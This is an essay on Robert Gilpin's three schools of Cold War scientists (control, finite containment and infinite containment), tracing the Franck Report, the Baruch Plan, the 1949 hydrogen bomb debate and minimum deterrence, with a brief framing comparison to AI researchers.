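# Cold War scientists' political schools on nuclear weapons, and whether AI researchers now divide the same way

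## Gilpin's three schools and the events behind them

Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb became influential advisers to the United States government after 1945, and they gave it conflicting advice. In *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, the political scientist Robert Gilpin (1962) divided them into three schools. The control school put international agreement first. The finite containment school accepted a limited nuclear deterrent while seeking agreements to cap the arms race. The infinite containment school held that the United States had to keep developing better weapons until its political conflict with the Soviet Union ended. Later writers have sorted the same people in other ways, for example by whether they advised officials in confidence or criticized policy in public. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now also advise governments on a technology they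 helped to build, and they may or may not divide along similar lines.

### How physicists came to advise on weapons

In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that led to the American bomb program. The wartime program, the Manhattan Project, drew in many of the country's best physicists along with refugees from Europe. One refugee, Victor Weisskopf, later recalled joining out of gratitude to the United States and fear of a Nazi bomb (Bridger 2011, *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*). According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein 1989), a history of the hydrogen bomb debate, almost no scientist challenged the work before Germany's defeat.

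In June 1945 a group at the University of Chicago under James Franck wrote a report urging the secretary of war to demonstrate the bomb on a barren island instead of dropping it on Japan, and then to offer to renounce it if other nations accepted effective controls. The government did not take the advice. Charles Ferguson's essay *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, published by the Federation of American Scientists and named after Gilpin's book, traces the control school to this report.

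After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the scientists drafted petitions, lobbied politicians, started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and formed a federation that soon took its present name, the Federation of American Scientists. The federation's *President's Message* describes a typical early member as a 26-year-old chemist who had gone to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory at a graduate adviser's suggestion. Bridger credits the movement with some success on only one of its aims, civilian control of nuclear energy. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency that ran American nuclear weapons development from 1947, but the scientists had wanted international control.

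The international plan had its best chance in 1946. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, led the drafting of a government report on how an international authority might control atomic energy. A version of it, the Baruch Plan, became the American proposal at the United Nations. Robert Levine's *Mixing Science with Politics*, a November 1962 review of Gilpin's book, notes that almost all the scientists agreed on the plan. The Soviet Union opposed it because it wanted its own bomb before accepting an arrangement that could leave the Americans with a monopoly. The scientists who had supported the plan now had to decide what to recommend without it, and they began to disagree.

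From 1947 to 1952 Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee (GAC), the AEC's panel of scientific advisers, and von Hippel (2024) describes him as the government's leading technical adviser on nuclear weapons in those years. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, several years earlier than the Americans had expected, and some advisers called for a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. It would draw its energy from the fusion of light nuclei and was expected to be about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The GAC advised against the crash program in October. On January 31, 1950, President Harry Truman announced that the United States would try to develop the weapon, and in early March, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books, a further secret order called for an all-out effort. The debate had lasted a few months, nearly all of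 it in secret, and it split what Galison and Bernstein describe as a tightly knit community. In 1954 the AEC withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance.

The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 gave scientists access to the White House again. President Dwight Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee, and physicists such as Hans Bethe and I. I. Rabi used their new positions to press for a ban on nuclear tests. Talks with the Soviet Union and Britain ran from summer 1958 to summer 1963, and scientists now negotiated as well as advised. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) follows the talks from their start, when a Conference of Experts met to work out how to detect a forbidden test.

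A moratorium on testing held for almost three years, until the Soviet Union broke it in August 1961 with about fifty tests in three months. One of them, at 58 megatons, was the largest nuclear explosion yet. The United States resumed testing underground that September. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in Moscow that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. Gilpin's book came out in 1962, before the treaty, and more than half of it concerns the test-ban disputes.

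### Gilpin's book and its thesis

*American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* began as Gilpin's doctoral research in political science at Berkeley. He wanted to know what ideas and attitudes influential scientists brought to nuclear policy, how they behaved once involved, and how government could make better use of them. The title of the opening chapter, "The Scientist as a Political Animal", indicates much of his answer. In his *Review of "American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy"*, the physicist Eugene Wigner called the book the first comprehensive study of the subject that he knew of and noted that it had many more references than pages (about 350).

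Gilpin argues that, in practice, nobody can separate technical advice from political judgment. An adviser who says that a test ban is workable is making judgments about seismology, Soviet intentions, and how much risk the country should run. Gilpin did not conclude that scientists should keep out of policy. In Levine's summary, the adviser and the official should both recognize that the scientist speaks partly as an expert and partly as a well-informed citizen. Levine, then at Harvard, thought economists had already learned a similar lesson. They had once presented the balanced budget as objective truth, but had since learned that choosing between a little more inflation and a little more unemployment depends on values.

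A dispute about hidden nuclear tests illustrates the thesis. The physicist Albert Latter had found that setting off a small bomb in a large underground cavity would muffle the explosion enough to escape the detection methods of the day. *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (1962), written by Herman Wolk, a historian at Strategic Air Command headquarters, and published by the Air & Space Forces Association, recounts what followed. Scientists agreed that the method would work. Bethe, who had taken part in talks with Soviet scientists in Geneva, nevertheless wrote in 1960 that the Soviets sincerely wanted a treaty and did not intend to cheat. Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, answered that such a treaty could not be policed or enforced and would rest American security on "Russian truthfulness". Both men accepted the physics but differed over how far to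 trust the Soviet government, a subject in which neither had any special training.

The Soviet Union resumed testing a year later, but this is weaker evidence against Bethe than Wolk evidently thought. Bethe's prediction was about secret cheating on a signed treaty, whereas the Soviet Union abandoned a moratorium and tested openly.

Technical and political questions were harder to separate when the estimates were uncertain. In Senate hearings in early 1958, as Jacobson and Stein report, one witness estimated that ten monitoring stations on Soviet territory would be enough to police a test ban, another said eleven or twelve, and a third said twenty-five. An AEC official testified that policing a halt to the production of nuclear weapons would take 3,000 to 3,500 inspectors, a figure that made the differences among the first three estimates hardly matter. These estimates, though honest, helped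 the case for a separate test ban, because the American position at the time tied a ban to a production halt and the contrast made that link look irrational. Senator Hubert Humphrey, who ran the hearings and favored a separate ban, had sought to create that impression. The AEC's own witnesses defended the link by arguing that production, not testing, endangered peace.

Gilpin was open to the same suspicion. Levine admired his book but thought Gilpin's view of the test ban was clearly closer to Teller's than to that of the scientists who wanted one. Levine complained that Gilpin never said so, even though the book's main point was that such views color analysis. Wigner judged the book impartial, but he was hardly neutral himself. Bridger quotes him making a common argument for the hydrogen bomb, that once a great weapon is clearly possible, somebody will soon build it. Levine's complaint is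 a reason to treat Gilpin's description of the finite containment scientists with some care, but it does not discredit the history he tells.

### The three schools

The schools disagreed about how much nuclear force the United States needed and what could end the arms race. "Containment" was the American policy of holding Soviet power within its existing bounds. The finite containment school thought a limited arsenal was enough to do this. The infinite containment school thought no such limit could be set while the conflict lasted. This second position is called "military superiority" from here on because that name is plainer, but its supporters also believed that nuclear weapons could be controlled in a completely open world, of the kind envisaged in the Baruch Plan. They thought the arms race was unavoidable only until the political conflict behind it was settled.

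| School | Main danger seen | Policy wanted | Leading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A nuclear arms race that no international body restrains | International control ahead of everything else | James Franck, Linus Pauling, Philip Morrison |
| Finite containment | Soviet power, but also an arms race without limit | A limited deterrent, accepted reluctantly, and a constant search for agreements | J. Robert Oppenheimer and later Hans Bethe |
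| Military superiority (Gilpin's "infinite containment") | A Soviet lead in weapons while the political conflict goes on | Continued weapons development until the conflict is settled | Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence |

The control school has nothing to do with the technical research that now goes by the name of "AI control".

### What Gilpin recommended

If advice is always political, a government gains little by searching for neutral experts. Gilpin proposed that it set scientists with opposing political views against one another, expecting each side to catch the other's errors. He also favored the "contracted study project," in which experts from inside and outside government meet over several months to develop policy suggestions for a broad area of national concern. They would discuss technical and political questions together. Ferguson's Federation of American Scientists essay adopted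 the contracted study project as the model for much of the federation's own work.

Left to themselves, officials tend to pick advisers who think as they do. Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel observed in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* that officials do this because they rely on an adviser's political and scientific judgment combined. Presidents routinely chose their science advisers this way. Some balance arose when opposing factions inside the executive branch set up their own advisory groups. Eisenhower's and Kennedy's science advisers, for instance, shared their presidents' interest in a test ban and helped them stand up to its opponents. Separate advisory groups are a weaker arrangement than Gilpin's because they report to different patrons and need never answer each other.

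Gilpin's remedy also has problems. A president who hears two eminent physicists contradict each other still has to choose between them, usually without being able to check what either says. A study that lasted several months and included outsiders would also have been hard to fit into the hydrogen bomb decision, which the government made in secret over about three months.

### What would make the classification a good one

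An official who wants to set opposed scientists against each other first has to know who is opposed to whom. A typology, which sorts people or views into a few types by stated criteria, can help with this. It can also save a lot of description, because if the types are sound, one or two of a scientist's opinions should be enough to guess most of the rest. But it can also mislead by making people look more alike, or more fixed in their views, than they were.

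A scheme for sorting scientists into schools needs criteria clear enough that two readers would place the same scientist in the same school. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Debate*, for example, sorts positions by explicit questions, such as whether nuclear weapons differ in kind from conventional ones or only pack destructive energy more efficiently, and whether defense policy should stress disarmament, arms control or more arms. Gilpin's line between control and finite containment is less clear. It depends partly on how reluctantly a scientist accepted the bomb, and in the late 1940s many scientists wanted both to build bombs and to pursue international control.

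For the scheme to hold, people should also stay in their school, or at least move for reasons it can explain. Galison and Bernstein found that most of the main participants in the hydrogen bomb debate changed their position on the weapon between the war and 1950, with Teller the most consistent. The scheme fails this test only if their principles changed too. Someone whose principles stayed the same could back research on the hydrogen bomb in 1947 and oppose a crash program in 1949 because the facts had changed.

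The hardest requirement is that a scientist's school, assigned from the hydrogen bomb debate, should predict their position on a test ban eight years later. If Gilpin derived his schools from the test-ban dispute, using them to explain that dispute only describes it again, and a fair test needs an issue that arose after 1962. According to Levine, Gilpin believed that the control scientists, after a decade without power, were returning to the debate by joining the finite containment side. If he was right, the three schools were becoming two. Wolk's Air & Space Forces Association article, published in October 1962, already described only two main camps.

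## The control school: international agreement first

In 1945 and 1946, most of the atomic scientists who took a public position held the view that Gilpin later assigned to the control school. They expected other countries to build the bomb within a few years, however hard the United States tried to keep it secret. They knew of no defense against it, and they thought an arms race would end in war unless governments agreed to stop it. They therefore saw an international agreement as the only real protection and wanted governments to seek one before the race started. A committee in Chicago made this case in June 1945, and a government panel turned it into a detailed plan the following March.

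### The Franck Report

The Chicago committee had seven members, among them Szilard, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, and Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted its report. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) claimed no authority on international policy and wrote as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware".

The committee first argued that the bomb could not be kept secret. British scientists already knew most of the basic facts, the French could catch up quickly, and Russian physicists had understood the essentials in 1940. Buying up the world's uranium would not work either, since the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the earth's land, almost certainly had some of its own. The committee estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level. This was a good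 forecast, since the first Soviet test came a little over four years later.

Could the United States simply stay ahead? Its industry could turn out more and bigger bombs, the committee answered, but a larger stockpile would not stop a surprise attack. It might even invite one, because an enemy afraid of being "outnumbered and outgunned" would be tempted to strike first, perhaps with bombs hidden in American cities. Ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy the industry and most of the population across 500 square miles or more. The only other protection the committee could think of was to scatter the country's factories and people so thinly that no attack would pay. (It put the area of the United States at six million square miles, about twice the real figure, which made scattering look easier than it was.)

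The report gave retaliation only a few lines. The committee thought it would be difficult because American bombs would have to be carried by air, possibly against an enemy whose industry and people were spread over a large territory. This part of the report has aged worst, because missiles later made retaliation much easier. The finite containment school based its case on retaliation.

The committee thought an agreement was possible because every government, including the Soviet one, would dread nuclear war. It saw "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" as the obstacle. It therefore proposed a demonstration, which it thought would damage trust less than a surprise attack on Japan. If the United States developed such a weapon in secret and dropped it on a city without warning, other countries would hardly believe that it wanted the weapon abolished.

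The report also had an argument for readers who thought agreement unlikely. If a race was coming anyway, the United States should want it to start late, because in five or six years it could have a substantial stockpile. In that case even a demonstration would be a mistake, since other countries would learn from it that the bomb worked. The committee allowed an exception if the public would not support further research without a demonstration, because waiting might then lose the country its lead. Somebody in the military-superiority school could have accepted all of this, since the argument rests on national advantage.

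The committee only suggested forms an agreement might take. An international board could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough to make bombs, though this would also rule out nuclear power. Or it could allow unlimited production and track every pound of uranium mined, which would require more trust. The committee wrote that "no paper agreement can be sufficient" in either case.

The public first read the Franck Report in a censored version, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed in May 1946. Wellerstein (2012) compared the texts in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*. Manhattan Project censors had removed the sentence that called an agreement to prevent nuclear war the "paramount objective" and warned that a surprise attack on Japan could destroy the chance of one. They also inked over a line in which the committee feared that such an attack would make other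 nations see the United States as a new Germany. Wellerstein finds no technical reason for these cuts.

### Who signed what

Ferguson's essay for the Federation of American Scientists mistakenly states that seventy Manhattan Project scientists signed the Franck Report. The seven members of the committee signed it. Seventy people signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated July 17, which Szilard circulated in the same laboratory a month later. Another published text of the petition gives the number as 68, but the National Archives copy lists seventy names, including Szilard's. Only Szilard and J. J. Nickson, a physician, signed both documents.

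The documents also differ in their arguments. Szilard told colleagues in a covering letter, *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (1945), that the petition rested "on purely moral considerations". In his first draft, which 59 people signed, he asked the president not to use the bomb at all in that phase of the war. He then softened it to win more support, asking the president in the final version not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them.

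Eugene Wigner also signed it and later argued for the hydrogen bomb, so a signature from July 1945 is poor evidence of which school a scientist would join in 1950.

### The plan of 1946

The government's own plan is usually named after Dean Acheson, the State Department official who oversaw it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the panel of consultants that wrote it. Oppenheimer was the only physicist on the panel. The other members came from a telephone company, Monsanto, General Electric and the Tennessee Valley Authority. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) describes how the five members began far apart and agreed on the essentials after about a month.

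They first tried to design a system in which countries promised not to build bombs and inspectors checked on them, but they gave this up. A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium, so a peaceful program and a military one look alike for much of their course, and inspectors have to work out what the operators intend. By one estimate, a single plant separating uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to know the technology as well as the people they were watching, and few able scientists would want the job. Worse, each country would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to start its own secret program.

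The consultants proposed that governments give up the dangerous work. A United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers and small research reactors, and could run some kinds of power reactor under license.

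Nobody would then need to judge why a government had opened a uranium mine, because "the mere fact of their mining or possessing it becomes illegal". The consultants called such a mine a "red light". The scheme depended on uranium being the only natural material able to sustain a chain reaction, so a bomb program had to begin with it.

They also planned for violations of the agreement. United Nations guards could not hold a plant against the host country's army, so the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among nations. If a government seized those on its own soil, other nations would be alarmed and would have similar plants with which to arm themselves. The plan therefore offered mainly warning. In June 1946 the American delegate who presented the official version thought a country that seized a plant could have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

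The weakest technical part was "denaturing", mixing the fuel for licensed reactors with other isotopes to spoil it for bombs. The consultants thought a country would need two or three years to turn the fuel of one such power reactor into a few weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode for lessons about AI, say denaturing is not technically possible. That is about right for plutonium but too strong for uranium, which is useless for a practical bomb when diluted enough. Without denatured plutonium, the Authority would have had to keep more of the power industry for itself, and governments would have had to give up more.

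### What Baruch changed, and why the Soviet Union refused

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the Authority and most of its powers but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no country could use its Security Council veto to escape. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place.

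Baruch had a point, because the consultants had promised warning in time for other nations to take "appropriate action" without saying what the action would be, and a warning is little use if nobody responds. But the veto was a poor thing to fight over. As Zaidi and Dafoe observe, the only real answer to a serious violation would have been the threat of war, which required no vote. Time's *Atomic Age the Inflexibles* similarly argued during the talks that a nation immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably also refuse its punishment.

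The order of the steps mattered more. The plan began with a survey of raw materials, which would have sent foreign geologists across Soviet territory while the Americans still had their bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could leave partway through the plan after giving up very little.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order five days after Baruch's speech. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months. Each would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. According to *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report from July 1946, the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered with a list of failed weapons bans going back to the ban on poisoning wells. The Franck committee had made the same objection to paper agreements a year earlier.

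Moscow gave some ground on inspection. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables from Stalin's archive, the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn warned in October 1946 that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet veto applied. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had meanwhile attacked the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further, and the negotiators admitted a stalemate in May 1948, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress.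 By the time of the commission's vote, Stalin had been running a crash program to build a bomb for more than a year, and a better-designed offer might not have changed his mind.

### The problem of trust

The Franck committee held that only a lack of trust prevented an agreement. Critics could reply that the same lack of trust drove the arms race, and that a plan that needed trust to begin could hardly create it. The committee had itself introduced its methods of control with the words "given mutual trust".

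The 1946 consultants responded by trying to reduce the need for trust. Under their plan, a country could see whether its rival was mining uranium, so it did not have to rely on the rival's promises. If the rival cheated anyway, the other countries could use their own plants. International staff would work in every country with dangerous plants, and eventually "there will no longer be secrets about atomic energy". The consultants considered this openness the firmest basis for security. They also asked doubters to name a better alternative, since the American monopoly would end with or without a plan.

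This is a good answer for a system that is already running. It does much less for the first few years, when only one side has bombs. The consultants assured Americans that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would still be "in a favorable position", which would have given a Soviet reader a reason to refuse. The consultants also separated the timetable from the design and left it for later negotiation, though it was the part on which the two governments most needed to agree. Openness would also require the Americans to share knowledge that others were going to acquire anyway, while the Soviet Union would have to open its territory before it had a bomb to deter anyone.

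### Szilard, Morrison and Pauling after 1947

The control scientists had lost most of their influence in Washington by 1947, and those who still wanted international control pursued it in different ways. Part of the idea survived in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the Federation of American Scientists essay cites. The agency was founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear power and to safeguard it. But it inspects plants that nations own, which is close to the arrangement the 1946 consultants had rejected as hopeless.

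Szilard preferred to deal with leaders. He published an open letter to Stalin in December 1947, and in 1960 he spent about two hours with the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, in New York, where they discussed a direct line between Moscow and Washington. By then he accepted that both countries would keep their missiles for some time, and he wrote about rules that might let them do so without a war. He had moved a good way toward finite containment, though he still wanted eventual disarmament.

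Philip Morrison, a physicist who had helped assemble the Nagasaki bomb, put more effort into persuading the public. He had served with Luis Alvarez, who later backed the hydrogen bomb, on the technical committee that advised the 1946 consultants about inspection. For the 1946 book *One World or None*, he described what a single atomic bomb would do to New York. *The Price of Defense* (1979), which he co-wrote, called for deep cuts in American forces but would have kept a smaller nuclear arsenal.

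In May 1957 Linus Pauling, a chemist who had not worked on the bomb, drafted a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests, a much narrower goal than that of the 1946 plan. He argued that fallout from every test harmed people's health and future generations, and that control would become harder as more governments acquired the bomb. He added that a test ban could be a first step toward general disarmament. About 2,000 American scientists signed within weeks. In January 1958 Pauling delivered more than 9,000 signatures, from over forty countries, to the United Nations.

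The petition did not explain how anyone would police a ban, and scientists disagreed about how much harm small doses of radiation did. Still, a test ban avoided much of the difficulty that had sunk the 1946 plan. Countries did not have to hand over mines or plants, and others could detect an atmospheric test from outside the testing country's borders. But a ban achieved less than the plan would have, because every government kept the weapons it had. The 1963 treaty stopped most of the fallout, but underground tests continued, and so did the arms race that Pauling had hoped a ban would begin to end.

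## The finite containment school: a limited deterrent and a search for limits

After the 1946 plan failed, the scientists of the finite containment school helped improve American atomic bombs, but they wanted to limit the build-up. Oppenheimer was their leading figure, along with Rabi and James Conant, a chemist who was president of Harvard. Bethe joined them later. In October 1949 they tried to stop the build-up short of the hydrogen bomb.

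### Three kinds of security

In a lecture at the National War College in Washington on September 17, 1947, Oppenheimer told officers and diplomats that the country was seeking three kinds of security at once (*The Open Mind*, Oppenheimer, 1955). He considered international control the best, because nothing else could make Americans as safe as they had been before the war. The second was technical superiority, which would keep foreign discoveries from surprising the country and would also deter an attack. The third was strength on hand, meaning air defenses, dispersal, and bombs ready for retaliation.

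These aims conflicted. A government that wanted only the largest possible stockpile in two years would tell as few people as possible about atomic energy. It would cut back research, which takes a long time to produce results, and put nearly all its effort into bombs of a known design. It would then fall behind in ideas and have the sort of closed national program that the 1946 plan was supposed to replace.

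Oppenheimer expected no early agreement. The plan required Soviet leaders to work closely with people their ideology defined as inevitable enemies, and he doubted that Washington had inducements or threats strong enough to persuade them. He thought anybody who expected the Atomic Development Authority to exist within eighteen months had "a kind of schizophrenia". Still, he thought the plan's reasoning was correct. Conant favored an easier bargain, in which countries would leave nuclear fuel in the ground and give up less of their sovereignty. Oppenheimer was "most reluctantly confident" that no easy solution would work.

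For the time being he looked for measures that served more than one aim. For instance, shipping radioactive isotopes to foreign laboratories won goodwill and brought back research results without giving anyone a bomb. He ended by disagreeing both with people who thought it was mad to hope for international control and with people who thought every other precaution was useless.

A control scientist could have accepted most of this lecture, apart from the weapons work. It supports the remark in the Federation of American Scientists essay that no sharp division separated the two schools. (The essay also credits the lecture with a bleaker passage, in which the bases for cooperation with the Soviet Union "were being eradicated". Oppenheimer wrote that a few months later, in *International Control of Atomic Energy* (Oppenheimer, 1948), an article for the journal Foreign Affairs.)

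### What the commission asked

Until the autumn of 1949, the school had little reason to fight over the hydrogen bomb because hardly anyone was working on it. According to Teller's later count, which Galison and Bernstein cite, three senior physicists spent a total of about eleven months on it from 1947 to 1949. The GAC supported this slow program, though Conant disliked it.

After the Soviet atomic test, Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners, called for an effort on the scale of the one that had produced the first atomic bomb. The AEC asked the GAC whether it should concentrate on fission bombs or pursue the "super", which would compete with them for neutrons from the same reactors. It also asked whether the United States would use a super if it had one, whether one would be worth two, five or fifty existing bombs, and how many scientists and plants and how much money it would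 require.

Eight of the nine members met in Washington on the last weekend of October. The ninth, Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect but could not conclude that the country should hold back.

Several members changed their minds within days. On October 21 Oppenheimer told Conant that it "would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", although he feared the country would come to see the weapon as the way to keep the peace. On the Saturday of the meeting the physicist Enrico Fermi still thought the United States had to explore it. Conant was flatly opposed on moral grounds. David Lilienthal, by now chairman of the AEC, told Conant afterwards that the committee might well have favored the bomb without him.

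### The report of October 30

The General Advisory Committee (1949) began by asking for more weapons. It was dissatisfied with the output of fissionable material and told the AEC not to dismiss new plants merely because they were expensive. It wanted more work on battlefield atomic weapons. It also backed the "booster", a fission bomb that uses a little fusion fuel to increase its yield.

It then explained why the super was so uncertain. The design at the time used a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a cheap, heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is hard to ignite, so the bomb would almost certainly also need tritium, a still heavier form that ignites more easily but has to be made in reactors. Scientists could not determine whether the deuterium would ignite from theory, or from any experiment short of exploding a bomb. The committee warned that many tests might be needed to produce a bomb that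 worked, or to establish that none would.

Even so, it gave a determined effort "a better than even chance" of success within five years, so doubts about the physics don't fully explain its advice. None of the eight members would endorse a high-priority program, mainly because of the destruction the bomb would cause. Once someone solved the ignition problem, adding deuterium would make the bomb more powerful, up to the largest size a ship or an aircraft could carry. A bomb that wrecked hundreds of square miles could not be confined to military targets, so using it would take "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had.

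This argument assumed that hydrogen bombs would always be enormous. The committee saw no chance that smaller ones could compete with fission bombs on cost. It was wrong, since later missile warheads used fusion at yields far below those it feared.

### Where the two annexes differ

All eight members agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong at that moment and that the president should comment on it publicly. They disagreed about how firmly the country should bind itself, and attached two statements.

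Conant, Oppenheimer, Lee DuBridge, Cyril Smith, Hartley Rowe and Oliver Buckley signed the majority annex. DuBridge was president of the California Institute of Technology, Smith was a metallurgist, and Rowe and Buckley came from industry. The six wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that owning it would turn world opinion against the United States. They also argued that an American program would not deter a Soviet one. If the Soviet Union built and used the weapon, they thought the United States could answer about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They believed the country could set an example of "some limitations on the totality of war" by choosing not to build it.

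Fermi and Rabi signed the minority annex. They used harsher language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they asked for less. They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop it, and its own refusal would depend on the Soviet answer. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country would have to test such a bomb before relying on it, and others would probably detect the test. Fermi testified in 1954 that one should try "to outlaw the thing before it was born" (Polenberg, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2002).

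If Moscow had refused, the majority would still have held back, while Fermi and Rabi would have regarded the United States as free to proceed. Galison and Bernstein complain that neither pair of arguments was complete. Fermi and Rabi did not explain why a Soviet super would make an American one necessary if, as they also wrote, atomic bombs were adequate for retaliation. Nor did anyone explain how the committee could have approved slow research for more than two years and then opposed the program just as others wanted to speed it up.

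The minority's position also had a practical difficulty. Its members wanted the president to tell the world that starting such a program was wrong "on fundamental ethical principles". A president who had said so could hardly start one a few months later because the Soviet Union had turned him down. The majority wrote that the bomb should never be produced, but also that the world was better off without it "until the present climate of world opinion changes", which sounds more like a postponement. At his security hearing, Oppenheimer maintained that the opposition could not have been "unqualified and permanent", according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

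The majority's position also seemed inconsistent with an article Oppenheimer published in January 1948. In it, he doubted that formally renouncing atomic weapons with limited inspection would be any use, because it would deepen suspicion and end the United States' lead. In 1949 he proposed renunciation with no inspection. One important difference is that in 1949 the United States would have given up a bomb it did not have and kept its existing ones.

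### Truman's decision

The members of the Atomic Energy Commission were divided. In the commission's memorandum in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth advised the president against development at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted him to approach Moscow secretly about controls first, and to go ahead if that failed.

Truman asked three men to advise him: Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and Acheson, now secretary of state. Johnson favored the bomb, so Acheson's view mattered most. Acheson had worked with Oppenheimer on the 1946 plan and heard him out, but could not see how to persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. On January 31, 1950, all three recommended a project costing $100 million to $200 million that would go at least as far as a test, though Lilienthal did so reluctantly. Truman approved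 it in a seven-minute meeting.

In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) told the public that the AEC would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Lilienthal had suggested the word "continue" to make clear that the work was not new. Truman (1950) gave Lilienthal more precise instructions in a letter from the President's Secretary's Files. The AEC was to find out whether the weapon was feasible, at a pace agreed with the Department of Defense, and nobody was to release further official information. The order to prepare for production came in March.

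In a poll at the time, nearly three-quarters of Americans supported the decision, though about half would have preferred to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union first. Fermi and Rabi had proposed something similar in secret.

Bethe took longer to settle on a position. He seriously considered joining the project in October 1949, until a long talk with Weisskopf persuaded him that even a victory won with hydrogen bombs would destroy the world they wanted to preserve. In February 1950 he said on television that the only good reason to build the bomb was that the Soviet Union might get it first and demand surrender. He asked the government to promise never to be the first to use it. After the Korean War broke out that June, he agreed to consult on the project, hoping that the bomb would prove impossible. He joined in earnest after Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable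 design in 1951, and he went on to campaign for a test ban. In 1996, as Bridger reports, he said he would have been happy "if we had remained ignorant". His reluctance to design the weapon and his campaign for a test ban make him about as good an example of the school as Oppenheimer.

### What the school wanted instead

The committee members who opposed the hydrogen bomb thought it would crowd out more useful weapons. By September 1950 Los Alamos had made good progress on smaller fission bombs, which might double the number of bombs in the stockpile. Dean, by then chairman of the AEC, told Congress that autumn that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up a hundred or more fission bombs. Around the end of the year a panel under Oppenheimer concluded that the Korean War had shown the value of fission weapons in small wars as well as large ones, and that a hydrogen bomb was unlikely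 within five years. The new design soon made that forecast obsolete, and the United States set off its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952.

Conant also wanted larger conventional forces in Europe and feared that the super would look like a cheap substitute for them. Lilienthal agreed, and told Truman that Americans already overvalued atomic weapons as an easy answer to their military problems.

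Oppenheimer added continental air defense to the list. In a February 1953 essay, also in *The Open Mind*, he complained that the country had done relatively little to protect itself against atomic attack. He recalled a senior air defense officer saying that the policy was to protect the striking force and not really the country, because defending the country was such a big job that it would interfere with retaliation. Oppenheimer counted this among the follies that secrecy made possible.

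None of these proposals set a number of weapons. The school wanted to limit the kind of weapon, and in 1949 it asked for more of the kind already in production. The name "finite" therefore overstates how limited its program was in those years, and the historian Benjamin Wilson has since accused moderate advisers of serving the build-up they hoped to restrain. Tactical weapons made it easier to spare cities, but they also gave commanders a reason to use atomic bombs early, in a war that might otherwise have stayed conventional.

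### How a smaller force can deter

Oppenheimer's 1953 essay comes closest to explaining how many weapons would be enough. He wrote that the twenty-thousandth American bomb would not "in any deep strategic sense" offset the two-thousandth Soviet one. He compared the two countries to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Strategists later developed this reasoning into "minimum deterrence", the view that a country needs only enough weapons to do unacceptable damage after it has suffered an attack.

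Suppose one country has 2,000 bombs and its rival has 200. The stronger country strikes first and destroys nine-tenths of the rival's force, leaving twenty bombs. Its air defenses then stop half of those, so ten reach their targets. If its leaders would not accept the loss of ten cities for anything they could win, they have no reason to attack, although they started with ten times as many bombs. Another 2,000 bombs would help them only if those bombs could destroy the twenty that survived the first strike.

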